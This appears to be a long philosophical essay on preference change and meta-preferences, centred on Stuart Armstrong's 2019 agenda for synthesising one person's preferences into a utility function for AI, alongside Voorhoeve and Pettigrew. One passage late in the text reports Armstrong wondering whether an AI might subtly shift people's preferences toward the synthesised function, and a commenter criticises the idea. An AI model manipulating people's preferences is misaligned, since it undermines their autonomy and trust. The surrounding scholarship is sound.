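Reflective judgements can also be bad. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, quoted in *Stanovich on CEV*, compares people who revise their own preferences to sailors repairing a boat at sea, who have to stand on some planks while they mend others and might be standing on a rotten one. He points out that Frankfurt's account allows higher-order judgements to be harmful ideas picked up from other people. The man who wishes he liked Woolf may only want to impress his friends. It can also be hard to tell whether someone who says they would prefer not to want something really has this preference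 or only believes they should have it.

The addict is a persuasive example partly because he has a first-order desire to abstain as well as a second-order volition, and the drug probably frustrates many of his other desires, such as keeping his job and his friends. If someone takes harmless pleasure in reality television and merely wishes they didn't, it is much less clear that the wish should override the enjoyment. This suggests that we should count meta-preferences alongside a person's other preferences without always letting them overrule the rest. Armstrong's procedure for building one utility function from a person's preferences at one time similarly lets meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences.

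People may also be unable to give themselves the preferences they would like to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself prefer the useless extras his company sells, to help him sell them. When he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all the extras. He remembers why he acquired the preference and chooses not to act on it. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine preference. Adopting a child avoids this problem because the prospective father does not have to will himself to prefer being a parent. He expects living with a child to change him.

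### Preferring a life together with its preferences

Pettigrew's second objection assumes that it is incoherent to prefer one thing while wishing to prefer another. The distinction Voorhoeve draws between limited and extended preferences in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* shows that this can be coherent. A person's limited preferences compare situations while holding fixed what they care about. Their extended preferences compare combinations of a situation and a set of preferences.

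As long as the smoker has her craving, she would rather smoke than abstain, but she would most like to abstain without the craving. We could represent these preferences with a single utility function that gives 3 to abstaining without the craving, 2 to smoking with it, and 1 to abstaining with it. The preferences are coherent, so they don't need to be corrected. But this doesn't give her second-order preference any special authority, since it is part of the same ranking as the others. What she should do depends on whether she can get rid of the craving.

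Two people can have all the same limited preferences and still want different lives. Voorhoeve imagines two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes equally. One would happily give up his taste for fine dining to gain a taste for music, if he then had enough chances to enjoy music, and the other would not. A utility function that covered only their preferences about food would be the same for both.

Voorhoeve's main target is Richard Arneson's proposal to measure people's welfare by how well they satisfy the preferences they would have for themselves after ideal deliberation. He argues that this measure must use extended preferences, because people have strong preferences about what they care about. Someone committed to ending world poverty wants poverty to end and also wants to keep caring about it. A good friend is prepared to take steps to keep the friendship from fading. A person who didn't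 mind which preferences they had, or who ranked them only by how easy they were to satisfy, could not have commitments like these.

But extended preferences can change, as Voorhoeve shows with the example of Paul, a struggling artist who might become a successful banker. We give a utility of 1 to the combination of situation and preferences that Paul now considers best, being a successful artist who cares about art, and 0 to the one he considers worst, being a struggling artist with a banker's preferences. Being a struggling artist who cares about art gets 0.8, because Paul is indifferent between that and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best combination and a 0.2 chance of the worst. He gives only 0.3 to being a successful banker with a banker's preferences. But if he became that banker, he would consider it the best combination and give it 1.

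If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, his welfare rises from 0.8 to 1 when he becomes a banker. This ignores his present interest in remaining someone who cares about art. If we use his present preferences throughout, his welfare falls from 0.8 to 0.3. But we then judge the banker by values he no longer holds, and must say he would be better off changing back, although he would disagree.

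Voorhoeve thinks compromises have both problems. Suppose we weight each set of preferences by how long Paul has it, and he has an artist's preferences for thirty years and a banker's for ten. Evening classes in art appreciation might then improve Paul's welfare while he is a banker, even if he saw no value in them.

Comparing 0.8 with 1 assumes that the artist's best combination and the banker's best combination have the same score, which is disputable. But Voorhoeve's difficulty does not depend on that assumption, because the artist and the banker rank the two lives in opposite orders. Voorhoeve also excludes changes caused by coercion, oppression or damage to Paul's ability to think, so we cannot dismiss either ranking on those grounds.

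Some changes of taste do not cause this difficulty. Voorhoeve describes a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant and then comes to prefer steak. Only her limited preferences have changed, as in Pettigrew's ice cream example. Paul's case differs because he does not regard art and banking as two sources of the same thing.

Voorhoeve concludes that we should consider measuring welfare with a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure and success in their main projects. The list would include the conditions people need to keep or develop the preferences they want. It would apply the same weights to everyone, so it would not fully reflect how each person sees their own good. Voorhoeve replies that no measure based on satisfying preferences can do this either, once we allow extended preferences to change. This is a serious argument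 against using a synthesis to measure welfare, but it does not determine which career Paul should choose.

### Meta-preferences with conditions

Armstrong points out in *Conditional meta-preferences* that many meta-preferences depend on what happens. Someone may want to be more generous whatever happens, but want to accept a philosophical position only if they hear a very convincing argument for it. They may also want to stop believing in a cause if putting it into practice leads to disaster.

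Conditions like these let a person approve of some ways of changing and not others. Aneri might be willing to value conformity more if years of police work convinced her that strict rules protect people, but not if she had just got used to obeying orders. We would then need to know why her values had changed to tell whether her present self accepted the change. This partly answers Pettigrew's first objection, since Aneri can say now which later preferences should count without knowing which she will have.

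But the conditions can be hard to interpret. If "convincing" only means that the argument convinces someone, a skilful speaker can satisfy the condition with a bad argument. People presumably mean that the argument should be good, but then we need a standard for good arguments, and the person's own standard may be among the things that change.

Other conditions are worrying even when they are clear. In another of Armstrong's examples, a person wants to believe something even if there is strong evidence against it, but wants to give it up if most of their social group turns against it. He describes this as a mix of conditional and anti-conditional, because the wish is meant to withstand the evidence but not the group's opinion. Many of us would prefer the wish to withstand the group's opinion but not the evidence. But making that change would replace the person's meta-preference with our own.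 To correct it on their behalf, we should look for support elsewhere in their preferences, such as a general wish not to be deceived.

Armstrong sees no deep division between conditional and unconditional preferences. Someone who loves chocolate could instead say that they love delicious things and find chocolate delicious, or that they would love chocolate if it were delicious. He thinks the choice between these descriptions often depends on taste, or on whether the person has already taken the relevant facts into account. But the choice matters if the facts change, because someone who loves delicious things would have no reason to keep eating chocolate if it stopped being delicious.

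### Following tastes one cannot predict

A person can also want to be able to follow different tastes at different times. Armstrong suggests in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* that this general wish could make it enough to assess someone at a single moment. Suppose we ask the man who wrongly expects to want a second apple tomorrow whether he would still want it if he turned out to prefer an orange. He may say today that he would rather have whatever he fancies at the time.

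We can now build a utility function from today's answers alone. It gives 1 for an apple today and 1 for whichever fruit he prefers tomorrow. The function does not specify which fruit that will be, so his false prediction does not affect it. If he had to order both fruits today, he would still order two apples, but the mistake would be in his beliefs, not his utility function. He could avoid it by waiting until tomorrow to choose the second fruit. A friend who knew how quickly he got bored could also use the same function to order an apple and an orange in advance.

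The man's meta-preference differs from the swimmer's persistence-conditional preference, which simply lapses if the swimmer loses interest, because it also supports a new taste that replaces the old one. It differs from a desire for variety too. Someone who only wanted variety would want an orange on the second day even if, for once, they would have enjoyed a second apple more. Armstrong does mention a more formal desire for variety and exploration as another way to get the same result.

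One commenter on Armstrong's post thought that many people strongly want to be able to follow their "illegible whims", a meta-preference the commenter had not seen anyone model well. The commenter also suspected that there is a fair amount of real inconsistency among meta-preferences of this kind. For example, someone might want both to follow their whims and to keep their resolutions.

The Unchanging Utility Solution treats everyone as if they had this meta-preference about everything, but real people can be more selective. Fernando may be happy to let his retired self choose meals and hobbies, but he does not want that future self to decide where the pension money goes. Luke resents his future wish to go fishing and does not want to follow his later tastes even when choosing how to spend his days. We therefore have to ask each person which choices this meta-preference covers.

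Following a taste can mean different things. Suppose Aneri says she wants to follow whatever tastes she has later. She might mean that she wants to satisfy them as fully as possible. In that case she should take the order-following job, which is the result Pettigrew objected to. Or she might mean only that she does not want to be stuck with her old tastes once she has new ones. This gives her no reason to choose one job over the other, since she could follow her later tastes in either.

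Finally, the meta-preference does not specify which later tastes qualify. Boredom might make the man want an orange tomorrow, but so might an advertisement or a drug slipped into his apple. He would probably accept a taste caused by boredom and reject one caused by the drug, and he could add a condition excluding tastes produced in ways he would object to. Police training is harder to classify. It would change Aneri gradually and with her knowledge, but it would be designed to make her more willing to conform, and her present preferences may not determine whether she objects to that.

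## Armstrong's procedure for building one function from a person's preferences at one time

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences, including their meta-preferences, into a single utility function. He wanted the function for AI, because an AI powerful enough to reshape someone's life needs an account of what that person wants. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he said that human values are contradictory, changeable, easy to manipulate and underdefined. Because they change, he uses the preferences a person has at one moment, or over a short period around it.

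Armstrong's procedure is to find the preferences in the person's own thinking and then combine them. He considers the first step more important because it determines what counts as a preference, though he finds that people have stronger opinions about the second.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the simpler method of working out what people want from what they do is impossible without further assumptions. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

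Suppose a woman scrolls through social media every evening. She may want to scroll and be good at getting what she wants, she may want to avoid scrolling and always act against that desire, or she may want nothing and scroll by reflex. All three explanations fit her behavior equally well, however many evenings we observe.

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the three explanations above are among the simplest, because they need little more than a record of what the woman does. A sensible explanation, with ordinary wants and biases, takes a longer program. The opposite explanation, in which she wants the reverse of everything and always acts against her wants, takes a program about as long as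 the sensible one. These results assume a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled what makes one reasonable.

Anyone who infers preferences therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observing behaviour cannot supply. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make rational use of limited time and mental effort. This would exclude the woman who always defeats her own aims, but we could not learn this assumption from behaviour either.

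### Comparisons inside a mental model

Armstrong assumes that people's preferences lie in the models they use to think about the world. His basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison a person makes in a mental model that varies one thing and holds the rest fixed. For instance, someone deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema pictures herself watching the film with him and without him, and judges that the outing would be better with him. Almost everything else about the world could be different without affecting her judgement.

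People may lie about what they want or fail to act on it. Armstrong points out that when people knowingly lie, their words differ from their thoughts, and he takes the thought to be the preference. This avoids the impossibility result because mental models are facts about the brain, not about behaviour. It also implies that two people who would behave identically in every situation could have different preferences. Armstrong accepts that no natural fact requires us to define preferences this way. Adopting this definition is the first and most important of the designer's normative choices.

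A partial preference also has a weight, which represents how strongly the person feels. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

To use these comparisons, we need to know what the symbols in someone's head refer to. Armstrong proposes testing guesses about this by prediction. If a researcher thinks a certain pattern of brain activity stands for hunger, the pattern should predict that the person will eat. If it appears only when the person is having sex, the researcher is wrong. Reading a wish to be rich from a brain would need much better scanners than we have, so in practice Armstrong would rely heavily on indirect evidence, such as what people say when they have no reason to lie.

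Some partial preferences may be unconscious, or unwelcome to the person who has them. For example, someone might be afraid of flying and wish they weren't. Fear of fairground rides is a less clear case, because people don't want to be too frightened to get on, but they don't want the ride to feel perfectly safe either.

### Why the questions must be short

At any moment a person is making very few comparisons, if any. Someone absorbed in explaining an idea is not thinking about her politics or her taste in music, though she could immediately answer a question about either. Armstrong therefore includes the comparisons she would make, even silently, if something prompted them, such as a friend's question, an email, or something on a television in the background. He calls these prompts one-step hypotheticals.

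The prompts must be short because a question can create a new preference. A long conversation could lead the person by small steps to a view she would have rejected at the start, and a questioner who wanted a particular result could choose the steps to get it. Armstrong wants something close to her first reaction, so he also imagines each prompt as the first she receives during the period.

The same rule limits which conditional preferences Armstrong can accept. He can accept someone's wish to eat something different from what they have eaten this week, because telling them what that would be takes very little information. But following a wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing would allow the kind of persuasion the rule is meant to prevent.

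Nobody could put every possible prompt to a real person, so an AI system would have to estimate her reactions. Armstrong expects many of these reactions to conflict, since different wordings bring different mental models to mind. One reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent answers that they later defend. For example, the reader might answer a question about the rights of a newly discovered Neanderthal tribe at random and then rationalise the answer. Armstrong replied that he expected a bit of both, but that the answers would not be completely random and the pattern of contradictions would be informative. He added that later rationalisation is not a problem because nobody will ask most of the questions.

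This does not show that the person had a view about Neanderthals before the question. If psychologists such as Payne are right that people construct preferences when asked for them, she may not have had one. Armstrong's definition allows for this, since it requires only that she would make the comparison if prompted. But the resulting utility function will then include many preferences that she has never had and will form only if somebody asks.

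Armstrong also gives less weight to judgements about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because the person's concepts may not work there. This lower weight reflects the designer's doubt, so it applies even if the person is completely certain of her answer.

### From many comparisons to one sum

The next step is to group similar partial preferences and extend each group to cover every possible situation. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a dislike of violence and theft in any possible world. It would still not apply to music or friendship, which other groups cover.

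Some concepts are hard to apply in unfamiliar situations. For example, it is hard to say what a preference for "natural" products implies in a world with very different technology. Armstrong suggests looking at what people associate with the word, such as health, tradition and a lack of pollution, because these ideas are easier to apply in such situations.

Before adding the extended preferences together, the designer has to put them on a common scale. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong says he uses a method that gives 1 to the best possible outcome and 0 to the average one. He has not found a method with all the formal properties he would like, but he thinks several are acceptable.

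The designer's choice of which outcomes are possible can matter a lot. Suppose a preference scores three outcomes 0, 5 and 10. The average is 5, so the scaled scores are −1, 0 and 1. If we add a fourth outcome that scores 45, the average rises to 15, and the scaled scores of the original three become −0.5, about −0.33 and about −0.17. The gap between the first and third has shrunk from 2 to 1/3, although the person feels the same about them as before. The preference now counts for one sixth as much in any choice among the original three.

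Finally, we multiply each scaled preference by its weight and add the results. Armstrong thinks conflicts are less of a problem than they seem, because few preferences are exact opposites and a weighted sum will lead to compromises. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

As an invented example, suppose the woman who scrolls every evening has a preference for scrolling with weight 3 and one for exercise with weight 2. If she spends the evening on one activity, the preference for it is fully satisfied and scores 1, while the other scores 0. An evening of scrolling is then worth 3 and an evening of exercise 2. If she could read her phone on an exercise bike and satisfy each preference to degree 0.7, that evening would be worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.5, more than either activity alone.

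By default, Armstrong uses a smoothed version of the minimum, rather than a sum, to combine identity preferences, which are preferences about what kind of person to be. Wanting to understand black holes oneself is an identity preference, unlike wanting somebody to understand them. He considers identity preferences more fragile than preferences about the world, and a sum would allow a large gain in one to make up for losing another completely. If someone wants to be both honest and brave, being perfectly honest and a complete coward would give a sum of 1 + 0, the same as being moderately honest and moderately brave, at 0.5 + 0.5. The plain minimum would be 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

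### Letting meta-preferences change the weights

Suppose the woman has no exercise bike but would like to care more about exercise. In Armstrong's procedure, a meta-preference like this changes the weights of the preferences it is about. One simple rule is to raise the weight on exercise by the strength of the meta-preference and lower the weight on scrolling by the same amount.

| Strength of the meta-preference | Weight of scrolling | Weight of exercise | Preferred evening |
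|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | Scrolling |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | Scrolling |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | Exercise |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Exercise |

She stays on the sofa if her wish to be different is mild and goes to the gym if it is strong. This avoids Pettigrew's complaint that the higher level always wins. Armstrong says that a vague desire to live up to some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. But the rule is also a choice. If a meta-preference raised the weight of exercise without changing the weight of scrolling, a strength of 0.6 would give exercise a weight of 2.6 and scrolling a weight of 3, so she would scroll.

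When meta-preferences conflict, we first combine them the same way as other preferences, then apply the result to the level below. Each meta-preference can affect only preferences below it in the order.

People can also have meta-preferences about how their preferences are combined. A philosopher might want higher-order preferences or simple preferences to count for more. Armstrong combines these meta-preferences by his standard method, then uses the result to adjust how the method combines the preferences below them. He accepts a wish for simple preferences to have more weight, but not a wish for the final function to be simple, because the second wish concerns the result rather than how to reach it.

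The person can therefore overrule some of the designer's choices. Adding preferences together is only a default, and so is the balance between long-term and short-term preferences. By default, a long-term wish to be thin does not automatically beat a short-term wish for cake, but many people have meta-preferences that favour the long term, and these would shift the balance. The designer makes other choices before the person has any say, such as what counts as a preference, how short the questions must be, and which method combines her first meta-preferences about method. Armstrong advises designers to notice when they are overriding someone with their own judgement, and thinks overriding may be inevitable because few people have thought much about preference synthesis.

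Armstrong hopes the details will not matter much. In the interview he imagines a person torn equally between two moral theories. An AI that weighted them 45 to 55 might produce a very different world from one that weighted them equally, but the person should find both worlds about equally good. This is plausible for small changes. In the table, strengths of 0.4 and 0.6 lead to different evenings, but she has nearly as much reason to want one as the other. The argument is less reassuring for larger changes, such as the choice that cut a preference's influence to a sixth. As a further protection, Armstrong includes very general preferences in the synthesis, such as not wanting everyone to die, which should pull it away from disasters.

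The procedure should correct factual mistakes, but Armstrong does not try to make the result morally good. If the person is bigoted or selfish, the utility function will reflect that.

### A robot with mixed preferences

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. Each of the robot's partial preferences has an average weight and a measure of how much that weight varies with the wording of the question. Armstrong wanted to use a real machine-learning system but could not find a suitable one. The example therefore shows how the steps fit together but does not test whether they would work on a person.

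The example exposes a weakness in the procedure. The robot has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one anywhere else, but the procedure has to compare them, so it gives the two groups the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt get a positive value, although common sense suggests that none should. Armstrong admits that these values are odd. They come from the rule for filling gaps, and nothing the robot wants supports them.

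The problem is then solved by the robot's meta-preference that only preferences about the bins should matter, which is strong enough to eliminate those about the belt. The robot also wants to treat eggs and cubes alike, but less strongly, so their weights become more similar but not equal. A third meta-preference is about the synthesis itself, and reduces each weight according to how much it varied between wordings. Its effect depends on its strength relative to a weight that the designer has given the standard method, so the designer still has to choose how easily that method can be overruled.

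Armstrong next adds a second robot. If we ask the first robot in advance, it doesn't mind which of them does the sorting, but halfway through the task it wants to contribute at least as much as the other. We must then choose between the robot's current preferences and those we expect it to have later. Armstrong says the procedure just needs a default if the robot has no meta-preferences. If the robot has a strong meta-preference for using its future preferences, the synthesis follows the ones it will actually have, even if it wrongly believes they will match its present ones. The synthesis would do the same for the man who wanted whichever fruit he fancied at the time.

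One reader of the toy model worried about building models of people from their answers to questions. People have trouble using a scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and they may not notice the inconsistency. The toy model specifies the robot's weights, but we would have to estimate a real person's.

### How long one moment lasts

The procedure cannot use a literal instant, so someone has to decide how long a period to cover. In an earlier post, Armstrong suggested perhaps a week.

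A very short period gives too much weight to passing urges. A function built from ten minutes of an evening on social media might give scrolling far more weight than one built the next morning. Armstrong compares this to overfitting, the statistical error of matching a model too closely to accidents in the data. Averaging over a longer period would reduce the problem, but would also give the person's preferences more time to drift and other people more time to manipulate them. A period that included Aneri's first year with the police would mix the values she had when she applied with those the job gave her.

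A week would smooth out most moods, and few people change their politics that quickly. But it would not smooth out a month of grief, and no single length of time suits every kind of preference.

No such period extends to Fernando's retirement, so his present wish to give to charity would count in full, while his later wish to give the money to his children would count only as far as he now wants it to. Armstrong's procedure is therefore an elaborate version of the view that people should go by the preferences they have when they decide. It would also support Luke's campaign against his own retirement, unless he now has other preferences or meta-preferences that count against it.

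### What the procedure leaves open

Armstrong excludes some preferences that refer to themselves. Suppose someone wants all simple meta-preferences to count for less. This is itself a simple meta-preference, so it would reduce its own weight. A wish for a simple moral system is also simple, so it could keep increasing its own weight. The rule that each meta-preference can affect only those below it prevents these loops, but it also leaves out wishes that do not fit into the order.

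He is more worried about people refusing the result. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he predicts that people would reject or want to change almost any account of their preferences just because it came from a computer. He considers this a perfectly reasonable meta-preference, but he has no way to include it, because the best synthesis for someone who holds it is one that nobody uses.

One suggestion is to involve the person in building the function, so that they are more willing to accept it. Armstrong also wondered whether an AI system might subtly shift the person's preferences towards the function, if we were confident that it was safe. A commenter asked why the system should not let people revise the function instead, since they would trust it less if they discovered the manipulation. The commenter seems right, because there is little point in keeping the questions short to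 avoid creating preferences if the system then creates them at the end.

The third problem is that many people want to keep growing morally. Some of this is compatible with a fixed utility function. People could still learn facts that change what they support, as when someone wants to be an anarchist only if anarchism would make humanity flourish. They could also agree to adopt a role, or even to change their values, when this served the values they already had. But Armstrong concedes that this does not capture everything he means by moral growth. A plan to become a little less selfish each year would not capture it either, since the person would already know how their values would change. But if we simply let values change, they might drift at random.

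Armstrong distrusts the alternative of letting people idealise themselves until they no longer want to change. He imagines wanting to be more compassionate, becoming so, and then wanting to be more compassionate still. Eventually this imagined self values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and removes humanity to protect the mountains. Each change follows from the wishes of the previous self, but the original Armstrong would have been horrified by the result. He therefore prefers a messy synthesis that stays close to the person's original preferences.

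### Whether to aim for one function

Armstrong agrees that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He still wants one, mainly for stability. He thinks people will become better at changing their own minds, and that pressure to be consistent will push their preferences towards a utility function in any case. Someone whose preferences go in a circle, like the stamp collector's, will stop trading once they notice, so what they end up with depends on the order of the offers. He would rather choose the function deliberately than leave it to such accidents. Utility functions are also easier to move from one agent or situation to another than other ways of representing goals.

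Armstrong adds that a utility function can be as complicated as we like. If we define it over histories, it can even represent someone who wants their preferences to depend on the order in which they encounter things. So he thinks we lose nothing in theory by using a utility function, though we may lose something in practice.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree, because people's values are sometimes incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy with a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person's preferences may be incomplete here, and we can test this by adding £100 to one option. Someone who was indifferent would then prefer that option, but many people would still be unable to choose. No utility function can represent this. If both options get the same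 number, adding £100 to one must make it the preferred option. If they get different numbers, the function includes a preference the person doesn't have, as it does with the values on the robot's conveyor belt.

The usual argument for filling such gaps is that they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose someone swaps the democracy for the secure country, and then swaps that for the democracy with £100 less. They had no preference against either swap, but they end up £100 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Thornley and Petersen, who found that people can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. If so, people can have gaps in their preferences without losing out, and this argument does not show that a utility function must be complete.

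Their second criticism is that preferences are too thin. A preference only ranks one thing above another, whereas what philosophers call thick concepts, such as helpfulness, beauty and health, both describe and evaluate. To judge whether an action was helpful, someone has to work out what another person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that unless we know the reasons behind someone's preferences, we cannot predict how those preferences will extend to new situations in ways the person would endorse. They propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under each concept, then combines the evaluations as far as they can, and then decides. The model leaves options unranked if the person can't compare them.

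Armstrong's partial preferences preserve some of this information, since each belongs to a model with its own concepts, but the final sum discards it. The criticism about gaps is harder for him to answer, because his method must produce a number for every outcome. One could instead keep several functions or give each outcome a range of numbers, but the result would sometimes fail to recommend anything, and a machine that has to act would then need another rule. One commenter on the agenda doubted that a utility function was the right kind of object but agreed that we need some formal process of synthesis.

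Gordon Worley rejects the aim of keeping values stable and has argued that we should let them drift. He thinks people make value judgements from moment to moment, and that what we call their values are patterns we find in those judgements afterwards. The patterns change when circumstances change. He suspects that the wish to prevent this is mostly attachment to the values we happen to have now. He would let committed altruists lose their altruism as their lives change, partly out of respect for their freedom to change their minds.

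One critic objected that every value has a cause, so we shouldn't give up a value just because circumstances produced it. We can know why we hate needless suffering and still want to keep hating it. Another critic distinguished changing one's mind after a good argument from having one's brain altered by a cosmic ray, and thought only the second was worth worrying about. Worley answered that the idealised values this distinction relies on are even more confused than ordinary ones.

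Worley's argument gives Fernando little reason to stop caring which of his values survive. It is more persuasive as a warning against permanently fixing a person's values based on one week, which is close to Armstrong's worry about moral growth. Worley accepts that keeping an AI system near current human values may still be a sensible precaution.

### Nothing left to check against

Other readers doubted that the procedure could be carried out. One of them values positive conscious experiences but does not know how to tell which physical systems have them. Extending this preference to all possible worlds would require solving a very hard philosophical problem, and the reader did not see how standard machine learning could solve it. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belonged to the earlier step of finding out what people's symbols refer to, and agreed that machine learning could not yet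 do this. He also wondered whether preferences had to be extended to everything before being combined. However, moving the problem to an earlier step does not make it easier. If the reader's own concept of conscious experience does not determine which strange minds it applies to, studying the reader's brain will not reveal an answer.

Another reader pointed out that the utility function exists only in the AI system's model of the person, and that once we have chosen a model and a procedure, there are no "actual preferences" to compare the result with. Armstrong agreed, and said this was why he wrote of synthesising the function rather than learning it. He suggested saying, less starkly, that people have no consistent preferences, so the system looks for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties.

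*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that humans design too much of Armstrong's procedure by hand. It points to image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features by hand and then got better results from larger models with far more computing power. The post also argues that people are unreliable guides to how their preferences should be combined, and often say things about it that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out.

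In the interview, Armstrong responds to the comparison with image recognition by saying that researchers in that field can check whether a system has labelled a picture correctly, so they can find out which design works. For a person's values, he argues, there is no correct answer to check, and more data will not show how much to simplify them. That is a good reason for designers to state their assumptions, but it doesn't answer the complaint about unreliable advice, which applies directly to his use of meta-preferences about the synthesis.

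### After 2019

Armstrong labelled the agenda version 0.9 and intended to improve it before releasing version 1. He gave it a little over a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance of producing some ideas that would be very useful to other approaches. He also wrote a much shorter version of the agenda, in which he describes the main task as giving machines people's instinctive understanding of other minds.

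By September 2022 Armstrong's work had moved to cases where the model behind a concept fails. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), another podcast interview, he discusses what happens in these cases and how to carry the concept over into a new model. For example, physicists' concept of energy changed with relativity, but the new concept is clearly continuous with the old one. Three years earlier he had said that contradictory, changeable and manipulable values were relatively easy to deal with, but that underdefined ones were not. A preference for natural food, or for the welfare of conscious beings, needs the same kind of extension as the concept of energy, but physicists could test their new theory by experiment.

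## Taking a weighted average over a person's past, present and future selves

In Armstrong's procedure, Fernando's retired self counts for no more than Fernando now wants him to. Pettigrew thinks past and future selves should count in their own right. In his Aggregate Utility Solution, a person chooses using a weighted average of the values they have had, have now and will have. He compares a person's selves to the members of a group who want different things but must reach one decision. He borrows methods from economists and political theorists, who have studied that problem for decades.

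We could combine the selves' rankings of the options, or the expected utility that each self gives to each option. We could also combine their beliefs and their utilities separately, and then use the results to calculate how good each option is. Pettigrew prefers this last method.

### Why rankings are not enough

The obvious way to combine rankings is by majority vote. Suppose a person is choosing between careers A, B and C, and their selves rank them like this:

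| Self | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | A | B | C |
| Present | B | C | A |
| Future | C | A | B |

Two of the three selves prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each self's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences go in a circle, like the stamp collector's, so no utility function can represent them.

Other voting rules have problems too. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof about rules that turn the rankings of several voters into one complete and transitive ranking. Applied to one person with at least two selves and three options, it shows that no such rule can meet all of these conditions for every set of rankings the selves might have:

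- If every self prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
- The combined ranking of two options depends only on how the selves rank those two.
- No self is a dictator, whose preferences the combined ranking always follows.

Pettigrew accepts the ban on dictators, because if Aneri's present self were a dictator, she could never outgrow her present values unless doing so happened to serve them. But he rejects the condition that the combined ranking of two options should depend only on how each self ranks those two. His counterexample is the Borda count. With five careers, it gives 5 points to a self's first choice, 4 to the second, and so on down to 1, then averages each career's points across the selves. A self who ranks police work first puts it one point ahead of librarianship if librarianship is second, and four points ahead if it is last. The positions of the other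 three careers therefore affect the result, and Pettigrew thinks they should, because they give a rough idea of how strongly each self prefers one of the two careers to the other.

Voters in a Borda count election can gain by lying about their rankings. A person's past, present and future selves can't do this, because we would be combining their actual rankings. At most, a person who wanted to join the police but expected to become bookish later might train herself to loathe libraries, so that librarianship got fewer points. Pettigrew doubts that people can manage their preferences that skilfully.

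The main problem is that positions in a ranking are a poor guide to strength of preference. In both cases below, the past and future selves prefer A and the present self prefers B.

| | Past | Present | Future | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case: A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| First case: B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second case: A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Second case: B | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

A rule that uses only rankings has to treat the two cases alike, even though the present self hardly minds in the first and minds enormously in the second. If we know how much the present self minds, it would be strange to ignore it.

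### Beliefs and utilities

Averaging the selves' evaluations would take account of how strongly each self prefers one option to another. It would also respect unanimity, because if every self gives one option a higher expected utility than another, so does any weighted average. Pettigrew still rejects this method, because people can agree on what to do for conflicting reasons.

In one of his examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which might be a biopic of the president or a drama set in the city. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. Maura gives a biopic 3 and a drama −5, and Noni gives a biopic −5 and a drama 3. Maura is 75 per cent confident that it is a biopic, and Noni is 75 per cent confident that it is a drama. Going therefore has an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 for each of them, so they both want to go. But if we average their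 utilities, a biopic and a drama each score −1, because one of them would dislike the film more than the other would enjoy it.

Pettigrew concludes that when we know people's reasons, we should combine those rather than the conclusions they draw from them. This depends on his view that utilities are more than summaries of preferences. He also cites a theorem, proved by Philippe Mongin in 1995, which shows that when people differ in both beliefs and utilities, there is often no single set of beliefs and single utility function that together produce a ranking respecting all their unanimous preferences. Insisting on unanimity about options can therefore make it impossible to combine people's utilities into one function.

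In the end Pettigrew averages the selves' values but not their beliefs. The person uses their present beliefs, provided these take proper account of the evidence, including anything the person knows about what their other selves believe. All the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them loses out if the present self uses the best evidence available. But Pettigrew doesn't think their values are attempts to discover a single correct set of values. If a group asked you to decide for them and you used only your own values, the others could complain that you had ignored theirs, even if you had carefully found out what they were.

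This argument would fail if there were one correct utility function, because other selves' values would then be evidence about it, and we could treat those values like beliefs. Pettigrew agrees that some things are objectively better than others, but he finds it implausible that there is an exact fact about how much better self-direction is than conformity.

His rule gives each action *a* the value

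V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × [αₛ₁Uₛ₁(a) + αₛ₂Uₛ₂(a) + … + αₛₙUₛₙ(a)]

The symbols mean the following:

- *s* is a possible state, which specifies how the world turns out and what the person values at each time from 1 to *n*.
- P(s | a) is how likely the person now thinks *s* is, supposing they do *a*.
- Uₛ₁(a) is the utility that the person's first self in *s* gives to doing *a* and having things turn out that way, and similarly for the later selves.
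- αₛ₁ is the weight of that first self. No weight is negative, and the weights in each state add up to 1.
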